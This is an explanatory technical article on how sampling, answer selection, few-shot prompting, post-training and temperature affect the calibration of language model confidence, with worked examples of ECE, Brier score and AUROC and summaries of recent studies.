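# How sampling, selection and few-shot prompting change the calibration of language model confidence

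## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. When people use a language model to answer questions, they can give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is correct. The confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

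Calibration is a property of a confidence measure and a set of answers together, so changing either can leave the confidence miscalibrated. Three common practices make such changes. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer on each try. Selection draws several answers and returns one, either the most frequent or the highest-scoring. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question in the prompt, which shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. Calibration can also differ between base models, which have only learned to predict text, and post-trained models, which have been trained further on instructions, preferences or rewards.

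### Measuring the mismatch

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three confidence values (the figures are invented).

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.20 |

The model is underconfident in the first row, calibrated in the second and overconfident in the third. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of these gaps, ignoring their sign, where each row counts in proportion to its number of answers:

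ECE = 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.00 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.10

Real confidence scores take many values, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that it also tends to be too high, because chance variation within a bin produces a gap between confidence and accuracy even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

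ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Mean confidence in the table is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.73, a difference of only 0.02, because the underconfident and overconfident rows nearly cancel. For this reason, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mean confidence minus accuracy as a separate measure of overconfidence.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer at 0.60 costs 0.16, a wrong one costs 0.36, and so on down the table:

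Brier = (28 × 0.16 + 12 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64 + 21 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.211

Only 0.016 of this Brier score comes from miscalibration (0.40 × 0.10² + 0.30 × 0.20²). The other 0.195 would remain even if the model reported the true accuracy of each row, because 0.7 is far from both 0 and 1. A Brier score therefore means little without a reference point. On questions with four options, random guessing at a confidence of 0.25 scores 0.1875. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for a probability with each answer to 200 such questions, and five of the models scored worse than random guessing. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, even though Opus was underconfident on all four types of question.

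### How much of the error can be overconfidence

A model that is right 93% of the time has little room to overstate its accuracy. To make this exact, let bin b hold a share w of the answers, with mean confidence c and accuracy a, and write A for the accuracy over all answers. ECE is then the sum of two parts: O, which adds up w(c − a) over the overconfident bins, and U, which adds up w(a − c) over the underconfident ones. (Berta and colleagues prove that the same split holds for the underlying calibration error, without bins.) Confidence cannot exceed 1, so each term of O is at most w(1 − a). Adding the same quantity for the remaining bins can only make the total larger, and over all bins it comes to 1 − A. Hence

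O ≤ 1 − A, and U ≥ ECE − (1 − A).

An ECE larger than the error rate must therefore include underconfidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report such a case in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*. With one solved example in the prompt, the base model LLaMA-30B classified the sentiment of film reviews with an accuracy of 0.930 and an ECE of 0.163. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.070 of that ECE, which is the error rate, so at least 0.093, more than half, is underconfidence. These figures are means over ten runs, and the inequality also holds for means. Someone who mistook the ECE for overconfidence and scaled the probabilities down would have made the calibration worse.

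At the opposite extreme every bin is overconfident. Then U is zero and ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that attached 0.73 to all 100 answers in the table would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to check. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of the confidence to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as one half, so a constant confidence always has an AUROC of 0.5.

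Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. The chance of a correct answer varied evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. An estimator that always returned the overall average of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. The invented model above is hardly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.51, because its most confident answers are right no more often than its least confident ones.

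Models can also be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, with a probability for each. After they removed conjectures that were already solved or not soundly stated, 87 remained, of which the model solved nine.

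| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 |

Every band is overconfident, so the ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy. The forecasts add up to 53.67 expected solutions, but only nine of the 87 problems were solved, which gives an ECE of (53.67 − 9) / 87 = 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every problem would have scored. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, four were solved (23.5%), against 7.1% of the rest. These results rest on only nine successes, some of which share a proof strategy. The model had also picked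 the problems by its own scores, which in itself tends to push confidence above accuracy. Still, a mathematician could have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, though not to predict how many would be solved.

Recalibration fits a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on labelled examples. This can correct scores that are too high throughout, but a map that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix a bad ranking, which needs a different remedy.

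### Five measures of confidence

There are at least five ways to get a confidence number from a language model, and they seldom give the same one. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" (the values are again invented).

| Measure | How to obtain it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probability the model gives to the tokens of "Canberra" | 0.55 |
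| Answer share | Ask ten times and count: six "Canberra", four "Sydney" | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write down how sure it is, from 0 to 100 | 0.95 |
| P(True) | Show the model the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "True" | 0.80 |
| Verifier score | Have a separate model, or the same model acting as judge, grade the answer | 7 out of 10 |

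Each measure involves further choices. When an answer has several tokens, multiplying their probabilities penalises long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead. An answer share depends on which answer the responses are compared with. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of ten responses match the first one, while other researchers count matches with the most common answer. If the first response had been "Sydney", the same ten draws would give 0.4 by the first rule and 0.6 by the second. Stated confidence is coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 91.4% of the values from chat models without extended reasoning were multiples of 5%. P(True) comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). A verifier score may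 not be a probability. A grade of 7 out of 10 can rank answers, but ECE and the Brier score make sense only once the grade has been mapped to a probability of being right.

The choice of confidence measure can change ECE a good deal. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, has an ECE of 0.383 with the average likelihood of the answer's tokens, 0.576 with their summed likelihood and 0.320 with a true-or-false check like P(True). Which measure looks best may also depend on the evaluation metric. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a comparison on 50 hard science questions, answer share had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but stated confidence was better for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, chance could explain either difference.

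The same confidence measure can give different values for the same answer, depending on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four datasets and measured the token probabilities of those fixed answers in different contexts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change in context altered how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the size of their probabilities. Kim and Kang also insist that the confidence and the correctness label must refer to the same answer, a rule that is easy to break when a system handles several answers per question.

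### Three things a confidence can be about

Suppose that each time we ask the model the Australia question, it answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "Sydney" with probability 0.4, independently of earlier tries. The correct confidence depends on what the confidence refers to.

If confidence is about one particular response to "What is the capital of Australia?", its ideal value is 0 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Canberra". Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call the match between confidence and the correctness of a single response "response calibration". No practical measure gives the ideal value every time, so calibration is tested on groups of responses. Among responses with confidence p, a share p should be correct.

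If the number represents the model's chance of answering the question correctly, the correct value is 0.6, whichever response it gave. Yang and colleagues use the term "capability calibration" for a match between confidence and this expected accuracy, μ, which is the probability that a new response to the question is correct. They estimate μ from 100 samples per question. Kadavath and colleagues had already used the fraction of correct samples as the "ground truth" for a model's estimate of whether it knows an answer.

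The number can also be about the answer that comes back after a vote or a selection. With five draws and a majority vote, the returned answer is right when at least three draws are "Canberra":

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Best-of-N, which returns the candidate with the highest verifier score, could do much better or worse than a majority vote on the same five draws. If the verifier always scores "Canberra" highest, best-of-N is correct unless all five draws are wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99. If it always scores "Sydney" highest, best-of-N is correct only when all five draws are right, which has probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. So for one model and one question, the correct confidence can be 0 for the response "Sydney", 0.6 for the model's ability and 0.68 for the outcome of a five-way vote.

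The Brier score depends on the target. For response calibration, it compares the confidence s with the outcome of one response, and for capability calibration, it compares s with μ. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected response score exceeds the capability score by exactly the variance of correctness, which is μ(1 − μ) for a single question. Here μ is 0.6, so the difference is 0.24. A confidence of 0.6 has a capability score of 0 and an expected response score of 0.24, while a confidence of 0.9 has a capability score of 0.09 and an expected response score of 0.33. The same effect appears on a larger scale in a simulation by Xia and colleagues, where one estimator returned each question's true chance of success and ignored the answer. Its capability calibration was perfect by construction, but its Brier score against individual answers was 0.17, the average of μ(1 − μ) when μ is spread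 evenly between 0 and 1.

Confusing the targets can lead to poor predictions. Yang and colleagues predicted, for problems from the MATH-500 set, the chance that at least one of 64 responses from the model Qwen3-8B would be correct. Predictions based on the expected accuracy had a mean squared error of 0.0005. Predictions based on the correctness of a single response, which is the ideal response-level confidence, had an error of 0.1536, because a single failure doesn't show whether the model solves a problem one time in twenty or never. Response confidence is still the right quantity for a user deciding whether to believe a particular answer.

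An answer chosen from several samples needs its own confidence. *Confidence-Aware Aggregation for Multimodal Audio Reasoning* (Olvera, Stamatiadis and Richard, 2026) uses the winner's share of the votes for majority voting and the selected response's score for best-of-N. Neither number necessarily equals the probability that the returned answer is right. In the Australia example, as the number of draws grows, the share of votes for "Canberra" settles at 0.6, while the chance that the vote returns "Canberra", the right answer, approaches 1.

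### What sampling, selection and few-shot prompting can change

Sampling changes the answer, and it also changes the confidence if the confidence measure depends on the response, as token probability does. Selection changes which answer is returned but not the model's probabilities. This is true of both best-of-N and majority voting, which *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) treats as best-of-N where the score is the number of votes an answer receives. If each selected answer keeps the score it had as a candidate, those scores may no longer match accuracy, because the selected answers are a different set from all the candidates. Few-shot prompting usually changes both the answer and the confidence, but it changes only the confidence when the examples are in a later prompt that asks the model to judge a finished answer.

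A lower ECE after a vote or a better prompt may mean only that more of the answers are right. Yang and colleagues, in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer. If its accuracy A is below q, its ECE is q − A and its Brier score is q² + A(1 − 2q). With q = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.6, the ECE is 0.30 and the Brier score is 0.33. If voting lifts the accuracy to 0.7 and the confidence stays at 0.9, they fall to 0.20 and 0.25, although the confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real models also show this effect. Across 40 comparisons between stronger and weaker models, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67. Telling whether the confidence itself has improved requires the accuracy, the signed gap and a measure of discrimination.

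## Do the answers a model samples already reflect its chance of being right?

Answer share is the one confidence measure that comes directly from sampling. If it is calibrated without correction, a user can ask a question many times and take the most common answer's share as its chance of being right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that this works for many base models and offered a theory of why it works and when it should fail.

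### Grouping answers by meaning

"Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting answers requires a rule that sorts responses into groups. Nakkiran and colleagues write the rule as a function B, which takes a question and a response and returns an answer. The share of answer k is then the total probability of all the responses z that B assigns to it:

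π(k) = Σ p(z), over all z with B(z) = k

The researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so they sample 50 responses and count how often each answer appears. In mathematics, B extracts the final number or expression. For other questions, a second language model reduces each response to a short core answer, then judges whether two core answers, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle", mean the same thing.

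Errors in grouping responses by meaning can change the answer as well as the confidence. Suppose six of ten responses mean "Canberra" and four mean "Sydney". If a rule splits the "Canberra" responses into two groups of three, "Sydney" becomes the most common answer, with a share of 0.4. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) replaced a language model judge with a test of word overlap, both in training and in evaluation. When the answers were short names, AUROC stayed within 0.019 of its value with the judge. When they were full sentences, it fell by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another, probably because paraphrases share few words.

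Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated when the shares of its sampled answers match its accuracy across many questions. For example, when the most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, it should be right 70% of the time.

The match holds for the plurality answer but not for a response picked at random. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 on each of 100 questions, and the more common answer is right on 70 of them and the less common one on the other 30. The plurality answer's share is then perfectly calibrated, but a random response is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Assigning every response a confidence of 0.7 would therefore overstate its chance of being right by 0.12.

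### How predicting text could produce calibrated answers

Base models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that followed. This loss has no explicit calibration term, but Nakkiran and colleagues base their theory on the observation that a miscalibrated model could still lower its loss.

Take all the questions where the plurality answer has a share of 0.7, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. The model could multiply the probability of every response that gives the plurality answer by 0.643, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. This lowers the share from 0.7 to 0.6, since 0.7 × 0.643 = 0.45 and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If we treat all other answers as one group, the part of the loss that depends on the choice of answer changes as follows:

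Before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

After: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The relative probabilities of different wordings stay the same, so the whole loss falls by 0.023 per question.

In general, let c be the share of the plurality answer, a its accuracy and e^τ the factor applied to its probability. The change in loss is

L(τ) = ln(1 − c + c e^τ) − aτ,

whose slope at τ = 0 is c − a. An overconfident model can lower its loss by making τ negative, and an underconfident one by making τ positive. When c equals a the slope is zero, and because L is convex, no value of τ helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any grouping rule: the plurality answer's share is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on that share would lower the loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if it has little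 left to gain.

The theorem does not show that training finds these adjustments, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. They take this assumption from earlier work by Jarosław Błasiok and co-authors, who proved the weaker result that if small neural networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves almost nothing to gain from them. The assumption is plausible but unproved for real language models.

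### What the model must predict before it writes

A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability towards or away from an answer at the first token. The right multiplier for each possible token's probability is 1 − g + g e^τ, where g is the chance that the response will end in the plurality answer if it continues with that token. The table uses invented values to show the adjustment from 0.7 to 0.6 for the Australia question.

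| First token | Probability | Chance of ending in "Canberra" | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.20 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

"Canberra" starts with a total share of 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.70. The probability of "The" does not change, but the probabilities of the tokens after it must shift so that only 60% of the responses starting with "The" end in "Canberra". The new share is 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60. Because "Canberra" is right, lowering its share makes the result worse on this question. The adjustment still helps on average, because it applies to every question with a share of 0.7, and the plurality answer is wrong on 40% of them.

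Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities from the old ones and the chances g. So a model that can predict where its responses will end could represent the adjustment simply. It is a conjecture that such a model would also learn the adjustment easily.

To make their condition for calibration testable, Nakkiran and colleagues check whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model can do this without knowing which answer is right. The questions must also resemble the training data, so the researchers would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, for example, which is a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

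### Testing the theory

The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards, because the argument depends on cross-entropy loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration with chain of thought in mathematics, where a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. The theory allows miscalibration in these two cases but does not require it, so the result for base models is the strongest test of the theory.

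Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, with a chain of thought. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE.

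| Model and style of answer | Calibration of the plurality answer's share |
|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Nearly always good |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were also well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate base models had no lower calibration error than less accurate ones, so their calibration does not come from getting more answers right. Full-sentence answers were about as well calibrated as short phrases, even though the solved examples deliberately varied the sentence structure. These results are for prompts with five examples, and the experiments do not show how well calibrated base models would be without them.

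A further experiment tested the proposed cause. For five Qwen2.5 base models and all three styles of answer, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights to predict the model's own answers to GSM8K problems from the question alone. For chain of thought, this meant jumping straight to the answer that the reasoning would have reached. They measured the remaining error as

gap = log loss of the predictor − entropy of the model's answers,

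which is zero for a perfect prediction. Computing the gap requires no correct answers, only questions and samples. Models with a small gap also had a low calibration error, as the theory implies. However, there were only 15 combinations of model and style, and those with a large gap were the chain-of-thought ones plus the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore owes much to the difference between answering directly and reasoning first, which other features of the two styles might also explain.

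### What post-training does to the answers

The closest comparison of training stages comes from three models of one lineage. Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model. Zephyr-7b-sft-full adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Zephyr-7b-dpo-full adds direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but one lineage is not enough to separate the effect of the new loss from that of the new data. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, which would also include supervised fine-tuning, even though it harmed calibration comparatively little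 here.

A reward for correct answers removes the pressure towards calibration. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. If the model gives A with probability s, its expected reward is

0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,

which is largest at s = 1. The best strategy is to answer A every time, which gives it an answer share of 1 and an accuracy of 0.6. Cross-entropy loss would have been lowest at s = 0.6.

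Preference training can have a similar effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two explanations for overconfidence from earlier research. One is that reward models, which score responses during training, tend to score confident responses higher whether or not they are right. The other is "preference collapse", in which training suppresses alternatives that may be correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* also attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse.

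*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each stage of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, makes a model's outputs less varied. Answer shares can stay calibrated despite this if accuracy rises equally, for example if the most common answer's share and its accuracy both rise from 0.6 to 0.9. On hard questions, however, accuracy is often lower than the share. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found overconfident answer shares in commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, 2025) reports that adjusting the temperature can reduce such errors.

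### Why chain of thought makes base models underconfident

Base models are underconfident on mathematics problems when they use chain of thought because their reasoning often goes wrong, but in different ways across samples. Mathematics itself isn't the cause, since they are calibrated on these problems when they answer immediately.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and each step has a 5% chance of an error (again invented figures). The chance of a right answer is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Errors at different steps lead to different wrong answers, say eight with a probability of 0.05 each. Among 50 responses, the right answer gets about 30 votes and each wrong answer gets two or three. The plurality answer is almost always right, but its share is only about 0.60. On a set of such problems, the ECE would be about 0.40, all from underconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern on GSM8K,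 where the most common answer was nearly always right but had only a weak plurality.

Under the theory, the model could lower its loss by moving probability towards the answer its solutions reach most often. To do so from the first token, it would have to predict that answer before working through any solution.

A confidence of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated as an estimate of the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. It is too low only as an estimate of the chance that the answer chosen by the vote is correct.

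### Do reasoning models break the pattern?

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that answer share was well calibrated across model families and types of question, while stated confidence, P(True) and a measure based on token probabilities were not. These results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. The team collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 post-trained models, including reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered each prompt ten times. The average response ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

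Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. Müller and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into four true-or-false questions, one per option. Wrong responses then cannot scatter over many answers, which removes one reason the most common answer might have only a small share of the samples. They also summarised calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be 1 even if confidence were 0.2 too low in every bin.

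These differences do not explain everything, because Müller and colleagues also found good alignment on the arithmetic problems, which had open-ended answers, when they plotted accuracy against confidence. They did not test base models with chain of thought, so their results are not evidence for or against the underconfidence of those models. The results do suggest that a post-trained model's answer share can remain calibrated through long reasoning.

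The probability of the final answer token is less reliable. When Müller and colleagues had models answer with a single letter, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread the probability more. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but the developers have not published enough detail to test this.

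An answer's share of the samples can be informative even when token probabilities are not, because it also reflects differences between chains of thought. Suppose six of ten chains lead to A and four to B, and each gives its final answer a token probability of 0.99. Judged by token probability, every response looks almost certain, but A's share is only 0.6. Müller and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for their results but did not test it directly.

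### Rewards that restore calibration

A correctness reward gives every wrong response zero, whether or not the wrong responses agree, so a model can learn to repeat one wrong answer. To discourage this, Yu and colleagues draw eight responses to each training question and add a bonus based on agreement. A right response gets a bonus equal to the fraction of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong response gets the fraction that disagree. If three responses are right and the five wrong ones all give the same answer, each wrong response gets a bonus of 3/7. If the five wrong answers are all different, each gets 1.

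The bonus cannot replace the correctness reward, because a model can get it by giving many different wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on the bonus alone, its accuracy fell to about 0.03 within 2,000 examples. They therefore add the two rewards and increase the weight of the bonus during training.

They tested the method on three instruction-tuned models and four sets of factual questions, with 16 responses to each question. The table gives averages over the four sets.

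| Model | Measure | Before | Correctness reward | With agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ECE | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ECE | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | ECE | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The bonus improved both calibration and discrimination, and average accuracy stayed within 0.02 of what the correctness reward alone achieved. Training with the correctness reward alone hardly changed the average ECE, so most of the miscalibration was there before training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse result, with severe overconfidence after such training in mathematics and code.

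The ECE values in the table are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Yu and colleagues compute confidence as e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the answer shares. Confidence is therefore 1 when all responses agree, and 0.51 when two answers have shares of 0.6 and 0.4. They compare this confidence with the overall accuracy of the model's responses, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues use the accuracy of the plurality answer.

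The bonus also does not guarantee calibration. When only two answers are possible, the fraction of responses that agree with a right one and the fraction that disagree with a wrong one both roughly equal the share of right responses. Right and wrong responses therefore earn about the same bonus, and the correctness reward can still push the model towards a single answer.

Other methods train the model to state a separate confidence instead of calibrating the spread of its answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes one called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence with each answer. Its reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. The expected reward is highest when the model gives the most likely answer and states its true probability. In the example with A and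 B, the model would answer A every time with a stated confidence of 0.6. That confidence would be calibrated, but A would make up all of the sampled answers, so its share would still be overconfident. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered the average ECE of all three models but also lowered their AUROC.

It is less clear whether training for calibration has to reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues derive that updates that improve one can work against the other. They train for the two separately and report about the same accuracy as standard training. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that accuracy and calibration both improved in mathematics and code when the model's confidence came from a differentiable readout instead of written text.

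In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues found that base models often remain well calibrated when their post-trained versions are severely overconfident. They therefore feed the post-trained model's response to the base model and use the average probability that the base model gives to the response's tokens as the confidence. This method scores one particular response, so it requires no repeated sampling.

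## How do temperature and the number of samples change the measured confidence?

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and found that the share of responses giving each answer was calibrated. Changing the temperature or the number of responses changes these shares, even though the model stays the same.

Temperature is a number T that reshapes the probabilities before the model picks a token. If token i has probability p(i) at T = 1, its new probability is

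p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over all tokens j.

A temperature below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose an answer is a single token and the two candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The first one becomes

T = 0.5: 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 = 0.845

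T = 2: √0.7 / (√0.7 + √0.3) = 0.8367 / 1.3844 = 0.604

and the second one falls to 0.155 or rises to 0.396.

Temperature does not change which of the two answers is more likely, so a majority vote over many samples returns the same answer, with the same accuracy, at every temperature. The share of samples that give this answer, which is the measured confidence, falls as the temperature rises. If a share of 0.7 is calibrated at T = 1, the share is 0.845 at T = 0.5, which is overconfident by 0.145, and 0.604 at T = 2, which is underconfident by 0.096.

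### Answers with more than one token

For longer answers, applying the formula to each token differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole responses. Suppose a model can give three responses to the Australia question. With probability 0.6, the response starts with "It" and continues with "'s Canberra" or " is Canberra", each half of the time. Otherwise the model answers "Sydney".

| Response | T = 1 | T = 0.5, each token | T = 0.5, whole response |
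|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.265 |
| "Sydney" | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.471 |

Lowering the temperature token by token raises the share of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.69, because "It" is the more likely first token. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses lowers the share to 0.53, because "Sydney" is the most likely single response. As T approaches 0, the token-by-token method always gives "Canberra", while the whole-response method always gives "Sydney". Ordinary sampling applies temperature token by token, so the effect of temperature on an answer's share depends on the answer's wording and on where in the response the alternatives split. The simple calculation for 0.7 and 0.3 is exact only for one-token answers.

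### Temperature as a correction

Researchers also use temperature to recalibrate confidence values they already have, without drawing new samples. In this method, called temperature scaling, they apply the formula to those values and choose the T that best fits the observed accuracy. This changes the confidence but not the answers.

In the best-known early example for language models, from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions, and that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected its calibration. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. This showed that training on human feedback had made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. The study covered one family of models, and later work has found no single temperature that suits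 all models.

A fitted temperature cannot move the confidence that a single answer is right across 0.5. It also leaves AUROC unchanged, as does any correction that preserves the order of the scores. The temperature used for sampling, however, can change the answers, their accuracy and their ranking.

### Answer shares change more than accuracy

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests how temperature and the number of samples change the confidence measured in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast events. The researchers drew ten responses to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0.

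| Measure | T = 0.2 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share of the most common answer | 66% | 30% |
| Mean number of different answers per question | 1.86 | 3.50 |
| Accuracy of single responses | about 37% | 33% |
| Mean stated confidence | about 50% | about 50% |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6. It then fell, partly because some responses were malformed; at T = 2.0, 8% had no answer in the required format. Stated confidence hardly changed with temperature, and its ECE stayed between 0.11 and 0.15. Answer share would have made the model look much more confident at T = 0.2 than at T = 1.6, although its accuracy was about the same.

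One possible reason agreement can fall so far without a loss of accuracy is that gains on some questions offset losses on others. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the more common one is right on half of the questions. If a higher temperature lowers that answer's share of responses from 0.85 to 0.60, the accuracy of single responses falls from 0.85 to 0.60 where the common answer is right and rises from 0.15 to 0.40 where it is wrong. Average accuracy is 0.50 at both temperatures.

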